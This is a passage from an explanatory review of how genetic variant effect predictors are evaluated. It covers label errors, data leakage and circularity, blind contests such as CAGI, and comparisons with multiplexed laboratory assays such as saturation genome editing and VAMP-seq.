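When models are scored by their agreement with expert labels, a perfect model's score equals the share of labels that are correct. A flawed model scores higher than that if more than half of its mistakes are also in the labels. If 90% of the labels are correct, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that is right 92% of the time could score anything from 82%, if it and the labellers never err on the same variant, to 98%, if the labels contain all of its mistakes. It scores 83.6% if the two sets of mistakes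 are unrelated. A researcher who chooses the model with the highest score could therefore easily choose the one that best imitates the labellers rather than the most accurate one.

The guidelines require more than 90% certainty even for a "likely" label, so 90% is a pessimistic estimate of label accuracy if laboratories judge their own certainty well. With more accurate labels, the problem affects only smaller differences between models. If 98% of the labels are right, a ten-point gap between two models must mostly reflect accuracy, but a one-point gap may come entirely from mistakes that a model shares with the labels.

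The arithmetic also assumes that every variant has one correct label, but some are neither clearly pathogenic nor clearly benign. *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants* identifies 70 variants that leave a cancer-related protein partly working and can raise disease risk less than a fully damaging variant would. Laboratories had submitted 55 of them to ClinVar and consistently classified 42 of those as uncertain. A model that gave such a variant an intermediate score would be correct, but a two-class test could not count that score as correct.

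### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Even when labels are unreliable, it may be possible to show that a model is more accurate than the people who made them. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to do this without knowing any of the right answers. Several people label the same items, and the method compares an upper limit on their accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

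The upper limit comes from how often people agree with each other. Two people who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least the chance that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one person is right, another is no less likely than usual to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. If two equally accurate people agree on 81% of items, neither can be right more than 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a group,

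average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs).

The strict version of this formula also counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit. For three people who agree 81% of the time, the limit is 93%. An approximate version leaves out these self-comparisons and gives 90%. The two versions converge as the number of people grows.

For the lower limit, the researcher scores the model by how often it matches a combined human label, such as the majority vote. The method assumes that where the majority is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than it repeats the error. The model then loses at least as many matches by being right as it gains by repeating errors, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its score. If this score is above the human limit, the model is more accurate than the average person in the group, though it may still be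 less accurate than the best person or the majority vote.

Xu and colleagues first tried the method where they knew the answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in each of 100 images and the most common shape in each of another 100. Both assumptions held. They then turned to language tasks with no known answers. In one, five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The approximate limit on human accuracy was 87.9%, and a model called SemBERT scored 91.9% on 10,000 examples. Xu and colleagues put the confidence that it outperformed the average person at 99.99%. On a smaller test of whether sentences were positive or negative, a model scored 97.1% against a limit of 93.9%, but with 1,821 examples the confidence was only 62%. These confidence figures allow for chance in the choice of examples, but not for the possibility that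 the assumptions are false.

A model that repeats errors in the labels can score higher than its true accuracy, so the score is not always a lower limit. The model in the table above is right about five of the ten mislabelled variants and repeats the error on the other five, so its score equals its accuracy. If it repeated six of the errors and was still right 92% of the time overall, it would score 94%.

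This can produce a false certificate. Suppose three experts are all misled by the same 8% of variants, and on the rest each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Their average accuracy is 82.8%. Each pair agrees on 83.4% of variants, so the approximate limit is 91.3%. The majority vote is wrong on 10.6%. Now suppose a model repeats all of the majority's errors and adds enough of its own to lower its accuracy to 82%. It still matches the majority on 92.6% of variants, so it would pass as better than the average expert despite being slightly worse. In this case, it would have failed the strict limit of 94.3%.

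Errors that only the experts share do less damage than errors the model shares with them. Errors shared only by the experts raise their agreement and therefore the human limit, which makes the certificate harder to obtain. In genetics, a model can come to share the experts' errors in many ways. Laboratories consult the same papers and population databases, and a model may have learned from the same material or from the laboratories' own labels. If a database contains too few people of African ancestry, a variant that is common among them can look rare to everyone who uses the database, and the model can make the same error. The method also applies only to variants that the laboratories classified definitely, because the label "uncertain" describes the evidence and makes no claim about the variant that could be right or wrong.

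Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions. For variants, that means finding evidence that the original labellers did not use. *A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms* (Mitev, 2026) suggests something similar for software that applies the ACMG/AMP rules. It uses a single laboratory's label only for comparison and bases the reference answer on expert panels, experiments with clinical follow-up, population data and other sources, weighted by strength. Reviewers must then assign every disagreement to one of six categories, only one of which is a fault in the software.

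A developer could use the proposal's five ways of excusing the software to explain away real errors, and Mitev works for the company whose product supplied the 97 demonstration cases. The proposal therefore sets some conditions in advance for counting a disagreement against the software, such as when two independent experiments and matching clinical evidence support the laboratory. It still gives the most weight to panels of experts, and any mistakes those experts share would become part of the reference answer.

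## Keeping the test data independent of the model

If the data used to test a model overlap with the data it learned from, its score comes out too high, even when the labels are accurate. Researchers call this problem circularity, or leakage.

Users of a variant effect predictor cannot easily see its mistakes, so a laboratory deciding how far to trust one often has little evidence except published test results. If those results are inflated, they can mislead people for a long time. When an image classifier has merely memorised its test photographs, its users soon notice because they can see it mistaking cats for dogs.

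### The same variants, or the same genes

Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015), in *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, tested ten predictors on five datasets and described two types of circularity. In type 1, the same variants appear in both the training and test data. In type 2, the variants are different but come from the same genes.

Suppose a predictor has memorised the labels of 40% of the variants in a test and gets 75% of the others right. It scores 85%, which ranks it above a predictor that has seen none of the variants and gets 80% right. The second predictor would be the better choice for a new patient's variant. Grimm and colleagues showed that comparisons that ignore circularity can produce this kind of wrong ranking, and can even rank an affected tool above an optimised combination of several tools. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance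 of Prediction Algorithms* measured the effect of type 1 circularity on seven predictors. All seven scored notably higher when the test included variants they had trained on, and their ranking changed.

Type 2 is harder to notice, because no variant appears twice. Imagine ten genes with 100 labelled variants each. In five of the genes 90% of the variants are pathogenic, and in the other five 10% are. A predictor that reads only the gene's name, and gives the more common label for that gene, would do as follows:

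| | Pathogenic | Benign | Predictor's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mostly pathogenic genes | 450 | 50 | Always "pathogenic" | 450 |
| Five mostly benign genes | 50 | 450 | Always "benign" | 450 |

The predictor classifies 900 of the 1,000 variants correctly, or 90%. But it gives every variant in a gene the same answer, so it cannot help a doctor who has found two variants in one gene and wants to know which is causing the disease. It also misses all 50 pathogenic variants in the mostly benign genes. On a test with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene, it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

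Researchers usually report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The gene-name predictor has an AUROC of 0.90 across the ten genes and 0.5 within each gene.

Real data have the same weakness. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of the gene's previously labelled missense variants that were pathogenic. This reached an AUROC of 0.74, about as good as the best score based on how little a position has changed across species. Mahmood, Jung and colleagues (2017), in *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets*, report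 that only 1.6% of the 4,203 genes in VariBench, a collection often used for testing, have variants with both labels. FATHMM, an older predictor, gives extra weight to proteins associated with disease. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* reports that FATHMM scored 0.327 on proteins whose variants all had the same label and 0.183 on proteins with both, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

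A gene's record can still be useful evidence, because some genes tolerate changes better than others. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the imbalance comes partly from this biology and partly from which genes researchers and clinics have chosen to study, and nobody has a reliable way to separate the two. Knowing which genes tolerate changes poorly helps when searching a patient's whole genome, but it adds nothing once the doctor has settled on a gene. It may even cause double counting, since the ACMG/AMP rules already give a point when a gene has few harmless missense variants.

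The problem also affects large models that score variants across the whole genome, including non-coding ones. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) evaluated such models in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* and found that their performance was inflated because pathogenic variants are more common in some genomic contexts than in others. For example, if most of the pathogenic variants in a test lie near splice sites and most of the benign ones lie far from any gene, a model can score well just by recognising splice sites.

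### Less obvious kinds of overlap

A test can fail to be independent even when none of its variants or genes appear in the training data.

An earlier predictor may have helped decide the labels, as software did for the boy in the British meeting. If an older tool decided a fifth of a test's labels and got 70% of them right, and all the other labels were correct, a perfect model would score 94%, while a model that matched the older tool on that fifth and was right about the rest would score 100%. Mahmood and colleagues credit Grimm's group with proposing this as a third type of circularity. Its effect on scores is hard to estimate, because databases often don't record which evidence went into a label. Where they do, researchers can remove the predictor's contribution and classify the variant again, as Tejura and colleagues did for one set of expert classifications.

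Population frequency can affect both a model's predictions and the labels used to test them. Laboratories call a variant benign if it is common enough. Livesey and Marsh (2025) explain in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* that a predictor that takes frequency as an input has therefore, in effect, been given many of the benign labels. Rastogi and colleagues removed every variant with a frequency above 5% from their test, but the remaining benign variants were still more common than the pathogenic ones. The best predictors that used frequency reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the best that did not. Two versions of a predictor called BayesDel show that this advantage comes from the more common benign variants. The version with frequency did better overall, but the version without it was better at telling very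 rare benign variants from pathogenic ones. This matters for patients with rare diseases, whose doctors have usually ruled out the common variants already. ClinPred and MetaRNN, which use frequency, also got worse on very rare variants but still outperformed most of the other predictors.

Related sequences also make it harder to keep the test data independent. Genes often duplicate during evolution, so many human proteins have close relatives, and a model that has learned a variant's label in one protein may simply reuse it at the matching position in another. Labels can carry over within a protein too, because a laboratory may count a known pathogenic change as evidence that a different change to the same amino acid is pathogenic. Rastogi and colleagues therefore also excluded any variant that shared a codon, the three-letter group that encodes an amino acid, with a previously labelled one.

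Finally, one predictor may use another's scores as input. CADD, a widely used tool, uses scores from PolyPhen-2, an older predictor that learned from clinical labels. Livesey and Marsh therefore count CADD among the predictors trained on such labels. Of the 97 predictors they compared, 53 were in this group, six had some exposure to human population data, and 38 had no exposure to either clinical labels or population data.

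### Splitting the data

The usual precaution is to hold some data back from training. In cross-validation, a developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. If the developer assigns variants to the parts at random, this prevents type 1 circularity but not type 2. The gene-name predictor would still score about 90%, because every gene would appear in all five parts.

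Splitting by gene solves that problem, because the predictor has no record for a gene that was not in its training data. Developers of sequence-to-function models often hold out whole chromosomes or long stretches of DNA instead, because the models' inputs overlap. For AlphaGenome, two positions a thousand letters apart share almost all of their input. But related genes can lie on different chromosomes. For example, the genes for the two kinds of protein chain in adult haemoglobin descend from a common ancestor but are on chromosomes 11 and 16. Keeping such genes together requires a split by sequence similarity, in which the developer groups related sequences and puts each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

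The right split depends on how people will use the model. A split by similarity shows how well a predictor handles unfamiliar proteins, but may understate its performance on new variants in familiar ones. For familiar proteins, a better test compares variants within each gene. Rastogi and colleagues did this by choosing equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene, which reduced the test from 10,456 variants to 2,140. Many predictors that combine the scores of other tools did worse on the balanced test, while predictors that had not trained on disease labels did not.

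Developers can easily split their data because they control what their own models are trained on. Researchers who compare other people's predictors have to find out what data each one was trained on, and sometimes they can't. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* could not fully check three of its ten best-performing tools for overlap, because those tools were trained on licensed data from the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD). Even when all the training data is disclosed, removing every variant used to train any of the tools may leave too few for a fair comparison.

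### Labels newer than the model

Testing a model on labels that appeared after its training data were collected avoids much of this work. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* tested REVEL this way. REVEL combines the scores of other predictors and was trained on labels available until October 2015. One of the paper's test sets contained only variants that ClinVar released between that month and December 2016.

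Rastogi and colleagues applied the idea to 60 predictors, none of which had trained on labels from after October 2021. They collected 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants added to ClinVar or HGMD between November 2021 and April 2023. Several predictors with quite different designs scored within a few hundredths of each other. Every predictor the study examined in detail did better on pathogenic variants from ClinVar than on those from HGMD, possibly because HGMD contains false claims, ClinVar contains easier cases, or both.

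New labels do not guarantee a fair test. The gene-only score of 0.74 came from this dataset, so the date limit had not removed type 2 circularity. Some of the variants may also have appeared in papers or specialist databases before 2021. A later cut-off date reduces one kind of circularity but may increase another, because newer labels may depend more on predictors. Recommendations issued since 2015 give the scores of some tools more than supporting weight, and Rastogi and colleagues warn that this could inflate the results for those tools and others like them.

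A predictor that skips difficult variants can also look better than one that scores them all. EVE, a model trained only on natural protein sequences, gave no score for 37% of the variants. Of the 26 predictors the study examined in detail, 23 did better on variants that all of them had scored, which suggests that the variants some predictors skipped tend to be harder.

Laboratory assays avoid clinical labels, but the drop in a tool's score from clinical labels to assay results does not measure how much circularity there was. Mahmood and colleagues found that REVEL's AUROC fell from 0.945 on ClinVar variants to 0.629 on a set of assay results. The AUROC of SIFT, an older tool that does not train on labels, also fell, from 0.848 to 0.631.

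### Blind contests

The strictest safeguard is to collect predictions before the answers are public. Structural biologists have done this since 1994 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers release the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the shapes determined by experiment.

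The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) adapted this procedure to DNA variants. Teams receive genetic data and predict unpublished results, such as an enzyme's activity or a patient's diagnosis. Independent assessors then judge the predictions without knowing who made them. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* (Jain, Bakolitsa and colleagues, 2024) reviews CAGI's first five rounds, which took a decade and drew 738 submissions to 50 challenges.

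The results were best for missense variants. In ten challenges on how such variants affect proteins, the selected methods had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experiments, compared with 0.36 for PolyPhen-2. The methods were much worse at predicting the size of an effect. On average, even the best method in a challenge had larger squared errors than a method that gave every variant the average result. Predictions about gene regulation were weaker. In one challenge, the best AUROC for identifying variants that change a gene's activity was 0.66, although noise in the experiment may partly explain the low score. Jain and colleagues, some of whom had taken part in CAGI, chose which methods to highlight after seeing the results, so these figures describe the leading methods rather than typical ones.

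Some challenges were close to medical practice. In one, teams received the genomes of children whose rare diseases a Toronto hospital could not diagnose. In two cases, the children's doctors accepted a team's proposed variant as the diagnosis.

CAGI also found that the leading predictors nearly always agree with each other more than with the experiment. In a challenge on the enzyme NAGLU, the two leading methods had a correlation of 0.82 with each other but about 0.6 with the measurements. For ten variants, the measurements disagreed with every method, and leaving them out raised the correlation with experiment to 0.73. Either the methods or the experiment may have been wrong about those ten, and only further experiments could settle which. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* reports the same pattern in a later challenge and suggests that predictors agree because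 they use similar features and training data. This supports the ACMG/AMP rule that several agreeing programs count as one piece of evidence.

Even blind contests can leak information about the answers. The data for two CAGI challenges, one of them about the drug warfarin, accidentally included clinical information. In two others, on Crohn's disease and bipolar disorder, Jain and colleagues found batch effects, which are technical differences between groups of samples processed separately. If a laboratory processes most of the patients' samples in one batch and most of the healthy people's in another, a model can distinguish patients from healthy people without learning anything about the disease. In a challenge to match genomes with descriptions of people's traits, one participant used information from the project's blog.

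Contests are growing, but they are slow, since a CAGI round typically takes two years, and they can cover only what laboratories have measured and not yet published. *Toward Advanced Quantitative Prediction of Missense Variant Effects* describes entering four challenges in the seventh CAGI, in December 2025, which together covered 52,691 missense variants. Teams could submit up to six predictors per challenge but had to name their preferred one in advance, which makes it harder to present a lucky entry as the team's best method.

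### Rankings that change with the task

Even with independent test data, developers still choose what to test, and with enough tests to choose from, they may be able to find one that favours almost any model. Livesey and Marsh (2022), in *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning*, observe that developers usually find their new predictor better than all earlier ones, which suggests that the developers' own tests are biased.

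*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 models trained on DNA sequences on the same 100 tasks. The tasks are to classify stretches of DNA, for example as promoters (where the copying of a gene begins) or splice sites, rather than to score variants. For each task, the study ran the sequences through a model without retraining the model, then fitted a simple classifier to its output.

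Six models came first in at least one of the 13 task categories, and none came first in more than four. Enformer, which ranked in the middle overall, led in three categories related to gene regulation. Evo-1 is one of the largest models in the comparison but was among the weakest in several categories. It was trained on the genomes of bacteria and similar organisms, while 12 of the 13 categories concern organisms such as animals and plants. A benchmark built mostly from bacterial tasks could have ranked it very differently.

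The leader also changed in 8 of the 13 categories when the classifier had only about ten labelled examples to learn from. On mouse enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost gene activity, Omni-DNA-1B led with 0.675 (on the same 0-to-1 scale used for FATHMM above) when all the data were available. With few examples, it dropped to 0.253, and a model called SPACE led with 0.379. The overall ranking was nearly the same whether the average weighted every task equally or every category equally.

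GENEB is biased against models designed for long sequences because few of its tasks depend on interactions across more than 10,000 letters. Retraining the models for each task might also change their ranking. Ledneva and colleagues attribute Enformer's lead on regulatory tasks to its training on laboratory measurements of gene regulation. Enformer may have learned something general about regulation from these measurements, or some of them may have come from the same stretches of DNA as the test data. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether Enformer's training regions overlap with the DNA used in each task.

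## Testing protein predictions against laboratory measurements

Blind contests such as CAGI need a steady supply of laboratory measurements, and for proteins, multiplexed assays can provide thousands at a time. Researchers put the variants into one population of cells, usually one variant per cell, and then separate cells with damaged proteins from cells with working ones. In saturation genome editing, cells with a damaged gene die, while in VAMP-seq a machine sorts the cells by how brightly they glow. Researchers then use DNA sequencing to count each variant among the surviving or sorted cells.

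### Counting the cells that survive

Saturation genome editing tests nearly every possible single-letter change in a stretch of a gene. Findlay, Daza and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate classification of BRCA1 variants with saturation genome editing*, applied it to *BRCA1*, a gene in which damaging variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. They used HAP1 cells, a human line that came from a leukaemia and has one copy of nearly every chromosome instead of two, so no second copy can make up for a damaged one. HAP1 cells die without working BRCA1 protein, which makes survival a measure of whether the gene still works. The experiment had four steps:

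1. For each exon, the team made a set of DNA templates, each with a different single-letter change. A stretch of 100 letters needs 300 of them.
2. They added the templates to about 20 million cells, along with Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Some cells repaired the cut by copying a template and so acquired its variant.
3. They collected cells 5 and 11 days later, sequenced the exon and counted each variant.
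4. They gave each variant a score, starting from log2(frequency on day 11 ÷ frequency among the templates).

If a variant makes up 1 in 300 of the templates but 1 in 1,200 of the edited copies on day 11, the result is log2(1/4), or −2. The team then corrected for differences in how efficiently cells are edited at each position and put all the exons on one scale, where the median synonymous variant, which changes a letter without changing the amino acid, scores 0 and the median nonsense variant, which cuts the protein short, scores −2.12.

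The experiment scored 3,893 variants, 96.5% of those possible in thirteen exons. It classified 72.5% as functional, 21.1% as non-functional and 6.4% as intermediate. ClinVar had no entry for 3,140 of them, and over 95% of those were also missing from gnomAD, a database that then covered more than 120,000 people. Because nobody was known to carry these missing variants, health records could hardly have been used to test them.

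The scores agreed closely with ClinVar's labels where they existed. Of 169 pathogenic variants, 162 scored as non-functional, five as intermediate and two as functional. Of 22 benign variants, 20 scored as functional. When the "likely" labels were included, for a total of 375 variants, the scores identified 96.7% of the pathogenic ones and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the benign ones. These two percentages slightly overstate the accuracy, because Findlay and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same 375 variants. Also, only 22 variants were firmly labelled benign, and 20 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 99%.

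This assay edits the cell's own gene, so it also detects splicing faults. The team measured RNA as well as survival, and found that 11% of the non-functional missense variants reduced the gene's RNA at least fourfold. Tejura and colleagues removed variants likely to alter splicing before combining assay results with missense predictors, which were not trained to detect such faults.

### Measuring how much protein is present

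Survival is a useful measure only for genes the cells need. VAMP-seq, short for "variant abundance by massively parallel sequencing", suits a wider range of proteins because it measures only how much of the protein a cell contains. *Multiplex assessment of protein variant abundance by massively parallel sequencing* (Matreyek, Starita and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and cites an estimate that up to 75% of the disease-causing variation in single-gene disorders makes a protein less stable, which tends to reduce the amount in the cell.

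Researchers attach a green fluorescent tag to the protein and engineer cells so that each makes one variant of it. *Multiplexed measurement of variant abundance and activity reveals VKOR topology* explains that if the variant misfolds, the cell destroys it along with the tag, and the green glow fades. The cells also make a red fluorescent protein, which corrects for differences in how strongly each cell uses the inserted gene. A machine sorts the cells into four bins by their ratio of green to red, and sequencing shows how each variant's cells are spread across the bins.

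The score is a weighted average of the bins, rescaled so that 0 means the protein is lost and 1 means a normal amount. Suppose the bins have values from 1 to 4, a variant that destroys the protein averages 1.2, and the normal protein averages 3.6. A variant with half its cells in bin 1 and half in bin 2 averages 1.5, so it scores (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ (3.6 − 1.2), or 0.125.

A protein can be abundant and still not work. Matreyek and colleagues had abundance scores for 25 variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic in PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours. Sixteen had low abundance and three had possibly low abundance. Four of the remaining six change the active site, where the protein carries out its chemical reaction. These four are inactive but present in cells in normal amounts.

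An unusually high score can also be a sign of damage. Cells seem to break down PTEN that is active at the cell membrane, so a variant that keeps PTEN away from the membrane may raise the amount of PTEN in the cell. The team found 41 positions where changes raised the average abundance above normal, and suspects that many of these variants impair the protein. A prediction that they are harmful would conflict with the assay but could well be correct.

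### How accurate the assays are

Tejura and colleagues used VAMP-seq on three of their ten genes and saturation genome editing on the other seven. They compared the results with ClinVar's labels using precision, the share of variants with an abnormal result that are pathogenic, and recall, the share of pathogenic variants that give an abnormal result. Precision ranged from 89.7% to 96.5% for VAMP-seq and from 93.4% to 96.9% for saturation genome editing. They describe recall as high only for saturation genome editing, where it ranged from 94.2% to 97.4%. The PTEN results suggest that VAMP-seq would have lower recall because some harmful variants leave the protein stable.

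Precision also depends on the share of variants that are pathogenic. An assay that gives the right result for 95% of pathogenic variants and 95% of benign ones has a precision of 95% if half the variants are pathogenic. If only one in ten is, the assay flags 95 pathogenic variants and 45 benign ones out of every 1,000 tested, and its precision drops to 68%. The uncertain variants that most need testing are probably closer to the second case, because Tejura and colleagues could reclassify 69% of the uncertain variants they studied as benign or likely benign and only 6% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

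Some results are neither normal nor abnormal. *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* reports VAMP-seq results for 8,891 missense variants in *TSC2*, one of the consortium's genes. Protein abundance was low for 14.5% of them, normal for 64.6% and indeterminate for the other 21%. An accuracy figure that leaves out indeterminate variants covers only the clearer cases.

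Even two experiments using the same method can disagree. Two groups applied saturation genome editing to the same part of *BRCA2*, another breast cancer gene, one in HAP1 cells and the other in mouse embryonic stem cells. Shin, Park and colleagues compared the results in *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2* (2026) and found conflicts for 1,052 of 6,208 variants (16.9%). Among patients tested through a Korean hospital over 24 years, they found 88 variants that both experiments had covered, 13 of which had conflicting results. The experiments gave opposite results for eight of the 13, and for each of the other five, one of the two results was uncertain.

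Neither experiment was consistently more accurate. The mouse-cell experiment gave a strongly benign result for a nonsense variant, although the medical histories of the nine patients who carried it supported classifying it as pathogenic. The HAP1 experiment gave a strongly pathogenic result for a variant that patients' histories suggested was harmless. HAP1 results clearly contradicted the classification based on other evidence for two of the 13 variants, and mouse-cell results did so for three, a difference too small to show that either experiment is more accurate. But for the 75 variants on which the experiments agreed, their result matched every existing classification that was not "uncertain".

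If both experiments tested a variant, *Reclassification of BRCA2 Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Saturation Genome Editing* accepts the result only if they agree. It also accepts the result for a variant that only one experiment tested, even though the other might have contradicted it.

### Comparing predictors with assays

Livesey and Marsh at the University of Edinburgh have made the largest comparisons of predictors with assay results. *Updated benchmarking of variant effect predictors using deep mutational scanning* (2023) covered 55 predictors and 26 human proteins. Their 2025 comparison covered 97 predictors, 36 proteins and 207,460 variants. Both used Spearman's correlation, which compares how a predictor and an assay rank the variants, so the two can use different scales. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

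Livesey and Marsh ranked the predictors by comparing them two at a time on each protein, and the predictor with the higher correlation won. Each comparison used only variants that both had scored, so that a predictor's missing scores on difficult variants could not give it an advantage. On the protein HMGCR, for example, a predictor called PANTHER had scored far fewer variants than its rivals, and its raw 2025 correlation was much higher than theirs.

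ESM-1v, a protein language model trained on 98 million unlabeled protein sequences, ranked first in 2023. CPT-1, which combines ESM-1v with another sequence model and information about protein structure, ranked first in 2025. CPT-1 won 92.8% of its comparisons and AlphaMissense won 90.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The top three predictors all used protein structure, which had given no clear advantage in the group's earlier work. Predictors trained on clinical labels made up more than half of the field but had the highest correlation for only seven of the 36 proteins.

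The correlations themselves were moderate. The best predictor for each protein averaged 0.58, with a range from about 0.3 to 0.8. Noise in the assays is one possible reason. If two runs of an assay have a correlation of r, and the noise in each run is independent, then a predictor that knew the true values would have an expected correlation with the average of k runs of

√(k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)).

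Matreyek and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.63 between runs measuring PTEN abundance, and combined eight of them. A perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.97 with the combined measurements, so noise would lower a good predictor's score very little.

Differences in what the assays measure probably matter more. In 2023, Livesey and Marsh compared different sets of assay scores for the same protein and found a median correlation of 0.54. Correlations were above 0.9 for nearly identical experiments and below 0.3 for some very different ones. A predictor with a correlation of 0.58 may therefore agree with an assay about as well as a second assay would. The 0.58 is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best of up to 97 predictors for each protein. Where a protein had several sets of scores, Livesey and Marsh also used the set that agreed best with the predictors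 in general.

Predictors that agreed better with assays tended to perform better on clinical variants. In 2025 Livesey and Marsh also tested 83 of the predictors on 819 proteins, measuring how well each separated ClinVar's pathogenic variants from other variants in gnomAD. Win rates on the assays and on the clinical variants had a correlation of 0.978 for predictors that had learned from neither clinical labels nor population data, and 0.839 for those trained on clinical labels. SNPred and MetaRNN, both trained on clinical labels, ranked first and second on the clinical variants but 13th and 18th on the assays.

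Livesey and Marsh attribute most of this gap to circularity, because they had not removed variants that the predictors had trained on. Clinically trained predictors might also have learned something about disease that assays do not measure. Livesey and Marsh doubt this, partly because VARITY performed about equally well in both comparisons. VARITY is also clinically trained, but its developers took great care to limit circularity.

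The figure of 0.978 describes the ranking of models that range from very weak to very strong. It is less useful for choosing between models that perform similarly, and some closely related models swapped places between the two comparisons. It also doesn't show whether a model's score for a particular variant is right.

An assay is not always a better guide to disease than a predictor. In the 2023 study, assay results for four proteins, including BRCA1 and the tumour suppressor p53, separated disease variants from others better than any of the unsupervised predictors did. Assays for several other proteins did rather poorly. For the enzyme TPK1, variants with better assay scores were actually more likely to cause disease, so disagreement with that assay would be weak evidence against a predictor.

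### What a normal result leaves open

Tejura and colleagues ran three smaller experiments to find out which assays suit which genes. The experiments measured a protein's abundance, its location in the cell and its ability to bind its usual partners. The team tested 30 genes in all three assays. Pathogenic variants had a detectable effect in at least one assay for 67% of the genes. They had an effect in only one assay for 40% of the 30 genes, in two for 13% and in all three for 13%. For the remaining third, pathogenic variants had no detectable effect in any assay.

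Across the 163 genes in this part of the study, 32% of pathogenic variants and 9% of benign ones gave an abnormal result. Among 100 pathogenic and 100 benign variants, 68 pathogenic and 91 benign ones would look normal. A normal-looking variant would therefore have a 43% chance of being pathogenic, compared with 50% before the test. A normal result from assays like these should barely change that estimate, though large multiplexed assays with high recall justify much more confidence. Under current rules, a normal result from an assay that misses 43% of pathogenic variants can still count as weak evidence that a variant is benign.

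Dominant-negative disorders are especially easy to miss. In these disorders, the faulty protein interferes with the normal protein made from the other copy of the gene. It has to be stable enough to do this, so a variant that looks mild can cause worse disease than one that destroys the protein. VAMP-seq alone would tend to rank the two in the wrong order. *Integrating thousands of PTEN variant activity and abundance measurements reveals variant subgroups* combines the abundance of PTEN variants with their activity and identifies new dominant-negative variants in cancers.

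A second assay can also explain an abnormal result. In factor IX, a blood-clotting protein, 39.5% of missense variants reduced the amount that cells released. The assay could not show whether the cells were destroying the protein or failing to export it. Microscope images suggested that 14 of the poorly released variants were stuck inside the cell. A drug that stabilises the protein might help in those cases.

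### When assay data become training data

Developers have begun to train predictors on assays because assays carry so much information about proteins. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncVEP, a family of three models trained to label variants as damaging or neutral using 18,556 examples in 1,576 genes. The labels came from multiplexed assays, published experiments, and descriptions of experiments that a language model found in ClinVar submissions.

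Kayaalp and colleagues compared FuncVEP with 47 existing predictors. The table shows the best FuncVEP model on each test and the best of the others:

| Test | FuncVEP | Best other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out functional labels (AUROC) | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Clinical labels (AUROC) | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| 58 multiplexed assays (variation explained) | 25.7% | 23.6% |
| New mutations in developmental disorders (AUROC) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
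| Mutation hotspots in cancer (AUROC) | 0.89 | 0.90 |

FuncVEP has a large lead only on the first test, where the variants came from the same collection as its training data. The developers kept those variants out of training, but both sets had the same sources and labelling methods. On the other four tests, FuncVEP is slightly ahead of the best existing predictor on two and slightly behind it on two.

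Part of FuncVEP's lead on the first test comes from its inputs. Kayaalp and colleagues trained a second family of models on clinical labels, using the same kinds of input. The best of these reached 0.91 on the functional labels, compared with 0.87 for the best existing predictor. The rest of the gain, from 0.91 to 0.97, may come from training on functional labels, but it may also come from learning patterns specific to this collection.

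The training data were also not purely experimental, despite the paper's title. Of the 9,199 neutral examples, 6,641 were gnomAD variants that the developers assumed were harmless. The developers selected assays by how well the results matched ClinVar, and kept 26 of 274. The model that did best on the clinical labels also uses scores from predictors trained on such labels as inputs, though the developers removed scores for variants that those predictors had trained on.

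As predictors train more on assay data, their agreement with assays becomes weaker evidence that they are correct. Suppose a model learns from VAMP-seq data that the four active-site variants in PTEN are normal. A test against VAMP-seq would score the model higher for repeating this mistake than it would score a model that correctly called the variants harmful. Leaving the four variants out of training would not fully solve the problem, because the model could still learn from neighbouring variants that changes to the active site do not matter.

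Five of the predictors were trained on assays, so in 2025 Livesey and Marsh tested each of these only on proteins whose assay data it had not used. Indirect use of assay data is harder to exclude. The developers of ESM-1v did not train it on assays, but they chose it from several candidate models because its predictions agreed well with assay results. Compared with similar models, it then did slightly better on assays than on clinical variants. Livesey and Marsh expect developers to optimise for any benchmark that becomes popular, and eventually to train on its data. Unpublished assays of new proteins would still provide a fair test, preferably if they measure something the model has not learned from.

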